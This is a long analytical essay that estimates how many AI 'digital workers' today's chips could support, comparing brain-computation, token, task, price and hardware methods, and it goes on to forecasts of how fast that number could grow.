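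The method also leaves out memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, a brain holds 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, which Carlsmith calculates would fill 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 15 million of them could hold only about 1,200 to 12,000 brains' worth of data. The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice to count arithmetic rather than memory. The memory comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because many copies of a model can share one set of weights in memory, while every person needs a separate brain.

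### Whether operations measure thought

Even with good software, the number of operations is a poor guide to how much thinking gets done. An ordinary processor multiplies two eight-digit numbers in a single operation. A person with pencil and paper needs a minute or more, and in one minute a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Nearly all of those operations are for other tasks, such as seeing the page, moving the hand and keeping track of the digits.

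Language models have a smaller but still large advantage in writing. A model with 100 billion active weights needs about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to produce a 750-word page. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at about 380 words per minute, so a person takes about two minutes to think 750 words. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the brain performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in that time, 600 times as many as the model. The gap is smaller when a model reasons at length before answering, because it generates many tokens that never appear on the page. For translation, however, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

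As Epoch AI noted, there were also many tasks in 2025 that AI systems could not do, however much inference they used. For any of these tasks that remain, the number of AI workers is zero, whatever the brain-equivalent count. A single rate for converting operations into human work is therefore too low for some tasks and meaningless for others.

One way to deal with this is to give each task its own computing requirement. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing as the easiest. For the hardest, it starts from Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and raises it to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient and AI will probably need more. This is more sensible than using one number for all work, but the figure for the hardest tasks still depends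 on a guess about the brain, and *GATE* allows for that figure being a hundred times too high or too low.

For the work that AI can already do, the brain method probably gives too low a count. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's useful inference, about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per day, was equivalent to around 100,000 brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Its token-based estimate was 7 million digital workers. Part of this seventyfold gap arises because the brain count assumes that brains run around the clock. Seven million digital workers correspond to about 2.3 million systems running around the clock, still about 20 times the number of brains. Each system would then use about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, within the range that Carlsmith finds plausible for a brain.

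### What the method is good for

The brain method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what AI can do today. Counts based on tokens require a model that can already do the task, so they are little use for work that AI can't yet do. The brain does all human intellectual work with a limited amount of matter and energy, so its computing power gives a rough idea of how many workers existing chips could support if software became as good as the brain's. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the chips already installed could support millions of workers, and a lack of computing power would not be what stops AI from doing a particular job.

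It is unclear whether a single model holding hundreds of conversations at once on one group of chips counts as one worker or hundreds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that counting operations avoids this question, although the result then depends heavily on how fully the chips are used and on knowing what a given number of operations means.

Comparisons over time are more reliable than the totals, because doubling the number of chips doubles the number of brain-equivalents, whatever a brain's true speed. The world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the past year, and at that rate it would grow a hundredfold in just under five years. Assuming 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per brain instead of 10<sup>15</sup> would therefore delay the estimated date of parity by about five years, if chip production could keep growing that fast.

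## Counting AI workers by tokens and finished tasks

Counting AI workers by the text that models generate does not require guessing how brains compute. The hard part is deciding how many tokens are equivalent to one person's working day. Reasonable estimates range from about 240,000 to several million.

### How many tokens OpenAI could generate

Epoch AI made its estimate for OpenAI and GPT-5 in October 2025. From press reports, it inferred that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, give or take 300,000. With 44% of them on inference, about 480,000 were available to run finished models. At peak speed with 8-bit numbers, these chips would perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. Epoch AI arrived at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day after allowing for 5% to 30% utilisation and for newer chips that can work faster with 4-bit numbers.

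OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active weights, so each token would take 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day by those figures gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The separate estimate from usage, about 20 trillion tokens a day, falls inside that range. It depends on the number of ChatGPT messages, which Epoch AI extrapolated from 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, and on an assumed average of 4,000 tokens per message. Since 4,000 tokens is about 3,000 words, far longer than most answers people see, the assumption is plausible only if the model does a lot of hidden reasoning. Combining both estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

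The researchers compared this with Google, whose models were handling about 35 trillion tokens a day in July 2025. Google's figure includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write, which weakens the comparison. When a company reports only the total, Thompson (2026), an analyst who tracks AI companies' token counts, assumes that its models read three tokens for each one they write. On that assumption, Google's models wrote about 9 trillion tokens a day.

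Reading also lowers the hardware estimate, because a model needs about as many operations to read a token as to write one, unless the system has saved the results of an earlier reading. If GPT-5 read eight tokens for each one it wrote and reused no saved results, the same chips could write only a ninth as many tokens, or about 1 to 11 trillion a day.

### How many tokens make a day's work

People think many more words than they say or write, so Epoch AI used the speed of thought, which it put at about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing nineteen trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

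The exact speed matters little. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, uses ten words per second, or 600 per minute, which would lower the result to 50 million. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Older counts made the same assumption. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each producing ten words per second. At the speed of human thought, those copies would equal about 1.4 million digital workers, whether or not GPT-4 could do useful work.

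Counting finished tasks avoids this problem. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives people and models the same software tasks, such as finding a fault in a program, and records how long the people take. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such tasks would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would be enough for 2.4 million to 24 million digital workers.

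The table applies each conversion to the same 19 trillion tokens. It includes the benchmark of AI research tasks on which models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

| Measure of a working day | Tokens | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought at 380 words per minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Thought at 600 words per minute | 380,000 | 50 million |
| AI research benchmark | 500,000 | 38 million |
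| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Digital workers could also use more tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests a benchmark for future systems of the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human working day. At 20 million tokens per worker per day, OpenAI's capacity would support only about 1 million digital workers.

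Epoch AI combined the conversions based on thinking speed and finished tasks into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day, which is well inside the range for METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed conversion mainly raises the top of the interval. The task conversion deserves more weight because it at least measures finished work. But all the tasks involve software, and a day of legal or marketing work could take far more or far fewer tokens.

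The same chips amount to only 100,000 brain-equivalents. This count is lower mostly because a model needs much less computing than a brain to generate language. Thought at 380 words per minute is about 8 tokens per second, which GPT-5 could produce with 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, 200 to 1,200 times less than a brain's 10<sup>15</sup>. GPT-5 loses part of that advantage because it uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think for the same work.

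### Extending the estimate to the world

Seven million digital workers on 480,000 chips is about 15 per H100-equivalent. Suppose every AI chip in the world were as productive as OpenAI's. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. If 44% of them ran inference, that would be 6.6 million chips and roughly 100 million digital workers. Scaling the 90% interval in the same way gives about 5 million to 4 billion workers.

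A hundred million AI workers would be ten times the number of human researchers and about 3% of the world's workforce. The interval runs from half the number of researchers to more than the entire workforce. The number of tokens is therefore too uncertain to establish whether AI has already reached parity with the world's workers.

The illustration probably overstates how much of this labour exists. The 44% share comes from one company whose business is selling access to language models. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Much of the rest ran recommender systems.

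The figure of fifteen per chip also changes over time, because capacity for running agents has grown faster than 8-bit arithmetic. The growth rates Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that, for the same models, each H100-equivalent supported about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start.

A reader of the blog Second Thoughts reached a similar total by guessing that one H100-equivalent could do the work of ten junior engineers, running five times as fast for twice as many hours a day. Sixteen million chips would then do the work of 160 million junior engineers. The reader said the factor of ten could be 100 times too high or ten times too low, which gives a range of 1.6 million to 1.6 billion. The similar total doesn't make the token estimate more reliable, but the range fairly reflects how uncertain the number is.

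### Checking the estimate with prices and hardware

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculated how much chip time replaces an hour of human work. On METR's tasks, models did 13 hours of human work for about $80, or about $6 per hour, at the prices OpenAI and its rivals charge software developers. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about $12 per hour, so $6 would pay for half an hour of chip time. One H100 could therefore do the work of two people. The Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough to do the work of 8 million people, or just under 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers.

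This estimate treats the whole $6 as payment for chips, but the companies that sell model access also make a profit. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025) cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that their profit margins can reach 75% or more. At 75%, only $1.50 of the $6 pays for computing. That buys an eighth of an hour, so the count rises to eight workers per chip. Amazon's rental price also includes a profit, however. If running an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of $12, the $1.50 would buy half an hour, and the two errors would cancel, returning the count to two.

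Falling prices also make a conversion like this go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Milkweed's estimate of AI systems as a share of knowledge workers is too low for another reason. It compares 8 million systems that never stop with people who work about 40 hours a week. Over a full week, those systems would work as many hours as 34 million full-time employees, which raises the share from 1% to 3.4%. Milkweed also assumed that every chip ran inference. If only half did, the share would be 1.7%.

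In March 2026, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated 6.8 million AI workers from hardware and about 8 million from revenue. The hardware estimate starts with 6 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. It puts 60% of them on inference, in groups of eight. Each group generates 3,000 tokens per second at its peak and averages half that, because operators keep capacity in reserve for busy periods. A worker generates 100 tokens per second while at work, so one group supports 15 workers.

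A hundred tokens per second is about 12 times the speed of human thought, or 2.9 million tokens in eight hours. This is close to the 2.7 million per working day behind Epoch AI's median, although 01.me based its rate on how fast leading agents run rather than on how much work they finish.

The revenue count uses the price of output tokens. At $15 per million tokens, an AI worker that generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month costs $864. AI companies' revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for 8.7 million such workers. The estimate rises to 10.9 million at the prices of cheaper frontier models and falls to 5.2 million at the price of Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the comparison.

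The two results count different things, so their similarity does not confirm either one. The revenue method counts employees who work 160 hours a month. The hardware method counts systems running at the same moment, and since they can run day and night, 6.8 million of them do the work of about 28 million full-time employees. The hardware method also starts from 6 million H100-equivalents, but the world had about 15 million at the start of 2026. Correcting for both brings the total to about 71 million full-time employees, more than ten times the published figure. The illustration's 100 million digital workers, who work seven days a week, equal about 140 million full-time employees.

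01.me also treats reading as practically free, because an agent's system stores the text it has already processed. This is only partly true. In the AI research benchmark, according to figures that Milkweed quotes, the models read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in each eight-hour run, which cost about $123. Even at Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens written, the writing would account for only about $12 of that. The benchmark's developers noted that storing text properly could have made the runs much cheaper.

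Reading from storage still costs money, however. Epoch AI calculated that an Apple engineer's reported allowance of $300 a day would buy about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, if the model read 25 tokens for each one it wrote and 80% of the reading came from storage at a discount. That is $60 per million written tokens, including the reading. At that price, the industry's $90 billion would pay for 2.2 million workers.

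### The same unit for each estimate

A newer estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, from 2025 to 2027. It calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could equip, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model. The chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, enough to match the weekly hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, enough to match the hours of 8 billion employees.

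The estimates are easier to compare when expressed as digital workers per H100-equivalent used for inference. For the newest count, this requires a guess at the chip stock. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it will reach about 135 million by the end of 2027.

| Estimate | Digital workers per H100-equivalent | What sets the number |
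|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 15 | Tokens per task and speed of thought |
| Milkweed | 6 | Price of finished tasks and chip rental |
| 01.me | 6 | 100 tokens per second per worker |
| Li and Bye, leading models | 0.7 to 4 | Sessions per chip |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | Sessions per chip |

In this unit, the three earlier estimates differ by at most a factor of three, although their published totals cover different stocks of chips and working hours. The spread in the last two rows comes from the choice of model. Leading models in late 2026 need more computing and memory per session than the systems behind the earlier estimates, but they do more work per hour.

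An hour-long session does not necessarily produce an hour's worth of work. Li and Bye compare only working hours, and note that agents can work much faster than people, with varying quality. 01.me estimates that an agent writing code or documents produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person without AI, so one running session could count as up to a hundred workers. A session that operates ordinary desktop software by clicking through its menus could count as less than one worker. On OSWorld, a test of such tasks, the best agent succeeded about as often as people (72.7% of the time versus 72.4%), but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

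### What an hour of AI work costs

In Epoch AI's figures for METR's tasks, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens in place of an hour of human work, which would cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. Epoch AI compares this with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time. Milkweed cites METR's comparison, which uses a Google engineer's average pay of about $144 an hour. In that comparison, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. In the AI research benchmark, an eight-hour run cost $123, or about $15 an hour, while each human expert was paid $1,855, or about $232 an hour.

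All these comparisons favour AI by a factor of roughly five to a hundred, but they leave out some of the cost. METR's figure covers only successful runs. If a model succeeds in half its attempts, the buyer pays for two runs to get one result, and someone has to check which one worked. An engineer who spends 15 minutes checking an hour's worth of AI output costs $12 to $25, more than the model does. In the research benchmark, $123 bought a run as long as the expert's, but the result was not necessarily as good.

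The number of workers can also be checked against prices. At $10 per million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $69 billion a year. 01.me puts OpenAI's annual revenue in early 2026 at around $25 billion. The two figures are compatible because many people use ChatGPT without paying and subscribers pay a flat fee. But $25 billion spread over 7 million digital workers is only about $1.20 per hour of work.

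If each of those hours replaced an hour of engineering that an employer would pay $50 for, OpenAI's customers would be getting a trillion dollars' worth of labour a year. Competition between AI companies could keep prices that far below the value of the work, but a more likely explanation for most of the gap is that a large part of the 19 trillion tokens goes to conversations that nobody would have hired a professional for. The 7 million figure describes what the chips could do on suitable tasks. Judging by revenue, most of them were probably used for other tasks in 2025.

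The same question applies to the chips now on order. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, prices will have to fall or many of the agents will go unused.

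### AI's words and humanity's

Comparing AI's text with everything people say and write seems to avoid the problem of defining a worker. In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day and all people about 100 trillion. Thompson puts the human total at about 213 trillion tokens a day, based on 20,000 words each for 8 billion people. Studies of daily speech suggest a lower total. A 2007 study found that people speak about 16,000 words a day, and a 2024 repetition with 2,197 participants lowered that to about 13,000. Adding 3,000 written words a day to the 13,000 spoken gives 176 trillion tokens a day for 8.3 billion people.

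Google reported in May 2026 that its models were handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), or about 107 trillion a day. That looks like half of all human speech and writing, from one company. Most of those tokens, however, are text that the models read. Google doesn't publish the split, so the amount written depends on an assumed ratio:

| Tokens read for each one written | Google's written tokens per day | Share of 213 trillion |
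|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 trillion | 50% |
| 3 | 27 trillion | 13% |
| 8 | 12 trillion | 6% |
| 25 | 4 trillion | 2% |

Thompson assumes three tokens read for each one written, a ratio typical of chat. Epoch AI uses eight for general requests, close to the average of about 6,000 tokens read and 800 written on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Coding agents read about 25 tokens for each one they write. Search summaries, which account for much of Google's traffic, condense several pages into a few sentences, so three is probably too low for Google.

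Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole industry processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If AI systems read between three and eight tokens for each one they wrote, they wrote between 49 trillion and 110 trillion of those, a quarter to a half of the human total. Thompson projected in February 2026 that AI's written output would overtake humanity's by June. These figures suggest that it was still some way short in the spring. If it then grew about tenfold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for total tokens, it would have caught up four to eight months later.

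Some of the traffic has grown more slowly. Google's direct sales of model access to other companies rose from 16 billion tokens a minute in April to nearly 32 billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If they kept growing at that rate, fourfold a year, closing the gap would take six months to a year. Either way, AI systems probably already write about as much as people say and write, or soon will.

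But people think far more words than they speak or write. At 380 words per minute for 16 waking hours, a person thinks about 365,000 words a day, and the 20,000 they speak or write are only 5% of that. The threshold for intellectual labour is correspondingly higher. It is about 840 trillion tokens a day for 3.5 billion workers at 240,000 tokens each, and about 4 quadrillion for all 8.3 billion people over 16 waking hours. In the spring of 2026, AI systems wrote 49 trillion to 110 trillion tokens a day, which is 6% to 13% of the first figure and 1% to 3% of the second.

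Both thresholds assume that a model's token does as much as a token of human thought. GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's tasks. At that rate, matching the workforce would take 2.8 to 28 quadrillion written tokens a day, at least 25 times as many as AI systems wrote each day that spring.

The count leaves out what the models read because agents read the same text over and over. Each time an agent takes a step, the model receives the instructions, the files and the record of all earlier steps again. Downing (2026) reported in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people for 1.4 trillion. Most of what the agents read was text they had already seen. Leaving out reading may still seem unfair, since it is a large part of many people's jobs and Epoch AI's 380 words per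 minute is meant to cover it. A fair count would include each document once, but companies don't publish the figures needed for that.

Written tokens are a poor measure of labour too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash uses 17 times as many per request as its predecessor, according to Thompson. Some of that extra text improves the answers, but 17 times as many tokens doesn't mean 17 times as much work. And an improved model that solves the same problem in half as many tokens would appear to do half the labour.

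Growth figures mix these effects with real increases in use. According to Interconnects, Google's models handled 9.7 trillion tokens in April 2024 and 480 trillion in April 2025. The 3.2 quadrillion of May 2026 is about 330 times the 2024 figure, but the world's AI computing power grew only about tenfold in those two years. Much of the increase must therefore have come from smaller models, more efficient software and stored text. Token totals also count a token from a small model that summarises e-mails the same as one from a model that writes a proof.

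Word counts are a poor measure of human intellectual work, because most of what people say in a day is conversation rather than work, and much of the best-paid thinking produces almost no text. A doctor may read for an hour to write a one-line diagnosis.

An individual user's token count can differ greatly from the labour it represents. Meta's 85,000 employees used about 60 trillion tokens in one month of 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1 million written tokens per employee per day. At the speed of human thought, that would equal four full-time assistants for each employee. Thompson also lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If each token counted as a token of human thought, that person would have had a staff of 84,000. If only written tokens counted, and 25 were read for each one written, the staff would be about 3,200. At the rate GPT-5 needed for METR's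 tasks, it would be between 100 and 1,000.

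## How fast the number of AI workers could grow

The estimate of 100 million digital workers is for the chips of early 2026, and its interval runs from about 5 million to 4 billion. If the number grows fast enough, this uncertainty matters less, because even a starting count of about 5 million would pass the human workforce within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for growth this fast, at a rate of 25-fold a year.

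### The case for 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the number of AI workers could grow by multiplying two trends. When they wrote in March 2025, the computing power available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let companies run about 25 times as many AI workers as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

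The hardware trend has continued. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, although that covers all AI chips, not only those used for inference.

The tenfold fall in cost comes from a comparison of prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022. By March 2025, a model that cost about $0.04 per million tokens did better than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This 500-fold drop works out to eightfold a year if spread over three years, or about fifteenfold a year over the 2.3 years that had actually passed.

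The paper also gives a reason to expect such a drop. Each year, developers were using 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, and better algorithms were cutting the amount needed for a given result by two-thirds. Together, these had the same effect as increasing training compute more than tenfold a year. As a rough rule, doubling this "effective" training compute halves the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability. The tenfold fall therefore depends partly on training runs continuing to grow.

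By the paper's estimate, AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. That ratio compares annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years. According to the paper, total research effort would still speed up greatly if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. AI effort would then grow about 24% a year, which is six times the human rate but far too slow to match human effort within a few years.

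### Slower and faster cases

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect the current rates to last. They estimate that the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the power supply, probably within a decade. So they calculate average growth over ten years under different assumptions. The table gives the yearly multiple for each factor, and the last column is roughly the product of the other three.

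| Case | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Rapid | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Conservative, after parity | No growth | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Aggressive, after parity | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

In the moderate case, people still do most of the work of improving AI. In the rapid case, AI systems improve AI software, and the better software speeds up the next round of improvements. The paper estimates a roughly even chance that this feedback loop would make progress accelerate.

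The other two cases describe the decade after AI research effort has matched that of human researchers. The conservative case assumes that AI reaches that point only when training runs can no longer grow, that there is no feedback loop, and that the remaining trends slow by about 30%. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

The conservative case is less cautious than its name suggests. It assumes that algorithms improve 2.5 times a year even though training runs stop growing, while the moderate case assumes 2 times a year with training runs still growing. Using 2 times in both cases would lower the conservative growth rate from five times a year to four.

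Even 2 times may be too high without larger training runs, because some improvements only help much at large scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains a bigger advantage over its predecessor as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers: a technique might save 10% of the computing in a small run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson still expects this to slow the feedback loop only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for growth in training runs to inflate the result.

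### Forecasts from training runs

Another way to forecast the number of AI workers starts from the chips that trained the model. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{training FLOP} \div \text{training time in seconds}}{\text{FLOP per token} \times \text{tokens per second per copy}}$$

The estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 comes from Tom Davidson, who used this formula in 2023. A training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 115 days implies chips that deliver 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. At 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, they could generate 3 million tokens per second, or ten for each copy. The estimate assumes that the chips are as efficient in inference as in training. AI 2027 assumes a utilisation of 30% to 40% for the leading developers' computing, whereas Epoch AI's range for inference is 5% to 30%, so the true number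 of copies could be as low as an eighth of the estimate.

For later models, the number of copies depends on how the computing needed to run each one changes as training runs grow. Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the weights and ten times the training data of the last. Training would then take a hundred times as much computing, so the developer would have a hundred times the capacity, but each token would take ten times as much computing. The number of copies would therefore grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

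Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms would offset the added cost of running larger models. By then, OpenAI was charging less for GPT-4 than it had for GPT-3 at launch. If the cost per token stays level, the number of AI copies grows as fast as the computing power used for training. Aschenbrenner expected AI to supply the work of perhaps 100 million people soon after it could do any professional's job.

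Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expected computing clusters in about 2027 to run millions of copies of an AI model at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would make them equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated the possible number of AI workers from total computing operations rather than speed. He calculated that the computing needed to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For instance, a training run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP uses as many operations as 320 million systems running at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a year. But to run them all in the same year, the developer would have to do as much computing in that year as in the entire training run.

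*Counting AGIs* shows how much these assumptions matter. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost anything a human professional can.) For 2030, the essay assumes a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP over 100 days and estimates in several ways how much compute a copy would need to run. Except for the brain estimate, the results below assume that each copy generates 13 tokens per second.

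| Assumption | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in proportion to training compute | 7,800 |
| The developer has 102 million H100-equivalents, and the model has 100 times GPT-4's weights | 20 million |
| Each copy needs as much computing power as a brain, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

The highest result is nearly 800,000 times the lowest. The essay describes the assumption behind the lowest result as the hardest to justify. Its overall range is tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and most methods give results towards the upper end. Other assumptions also affect the results. The token-based counts rise elevenfold if a copy only has to match human typing speed, and fall a thousandfold if a model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person for the same work.

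Forecasts of chip numbers have been accurate so far. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year and 40 million at the end of 2026. Both figures are close to the totals based on Epoch AI's sales data. *Counting AGIs* assumes that one developer will have 102 million in 2030, which is also plausible. To reach that, OpenAI would have to multiply its stock by 2.3 each year from the end of 2025, and the world's stock has recently been growing faster than that.

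*Counting AGIs* projected that the largest training run of 2026 would take about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 100 days requires chips that deliver about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 delivered about 40 times as much, so the formula would miss more than 97% of the company's capacity. Another developer may have done a run as large as the one projected, but the size of a training run is no longer a good guide to how many chips its developer has.

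AI 2027 avoids the problem by counting chips directly. In its scenario, the leading developer uses 6% of its computing power to run automated AI researchers. It runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. That is like going from 8 million to 31 million workers thinking at human speed.

The number of copies means little unless their speed is also known, because a developer can trade one for the other. In one of the forecast's examples, a thousand specialised chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The faster copies are useful for urgent work, but together they produce about a fifteenth as much text.

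### How fast algorithms improve

Most of the 25-fold growth comes from efficiency, so efficiency's growth rate matters more than hardware's. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a factor of 3 a year for language models.

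Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They assume that a model's ability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms and data:

$$\text{ability} = k \times \ln(\text{training FLOP}) + b$$

Here *k* is how much ability rises with more computing, and *b* is how good the training recipe is. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation was trained with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

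This figure is very uncertain because *k* differs between the Llama generations. The first two give yearly falls by factors of 5 and 4, and the third gives a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the figure of 20 but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It looks at how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less computing, and finds that the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. But the comparison includes models such as Grok 3, whose developer probably used far more computing than its ability required, which makes later models look very efficient by comparison.

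Progress looks much slower at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. This is well below the sixfold estimate, as one would expect if many improvements help only in large training runs, although leading developers also have methods they don't publish.

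Evidence from inside a leading developer supports a high rate. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues reach a similar estimate. They find that ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.3 units of that would have happened with no increase in training compute.

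### What work at the frontier costs

All these figures describe training, but the number of AI workers depends on how much computing it takes to run them. Better training methods can often reduce that too, by producing a smaller model with the same ability that needs fewer operations per token. But developers have also improved their models by letting them use more tokens. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which introduces a series of essays by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributes most recent gains in reasoning to extra computing each time a model runs. A model improved this way can still need a lot of computing to run, even if training it took little for its ability.

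The tenfold fall in price has a similar weakness, because it applies to abilities that models already had, such as matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU. Cheaper access to 2022-level performance adds useful workers only where work of that standard is still good enough. Customers who want an agent to spend hours on a programming task need a recent model and many more tokens.

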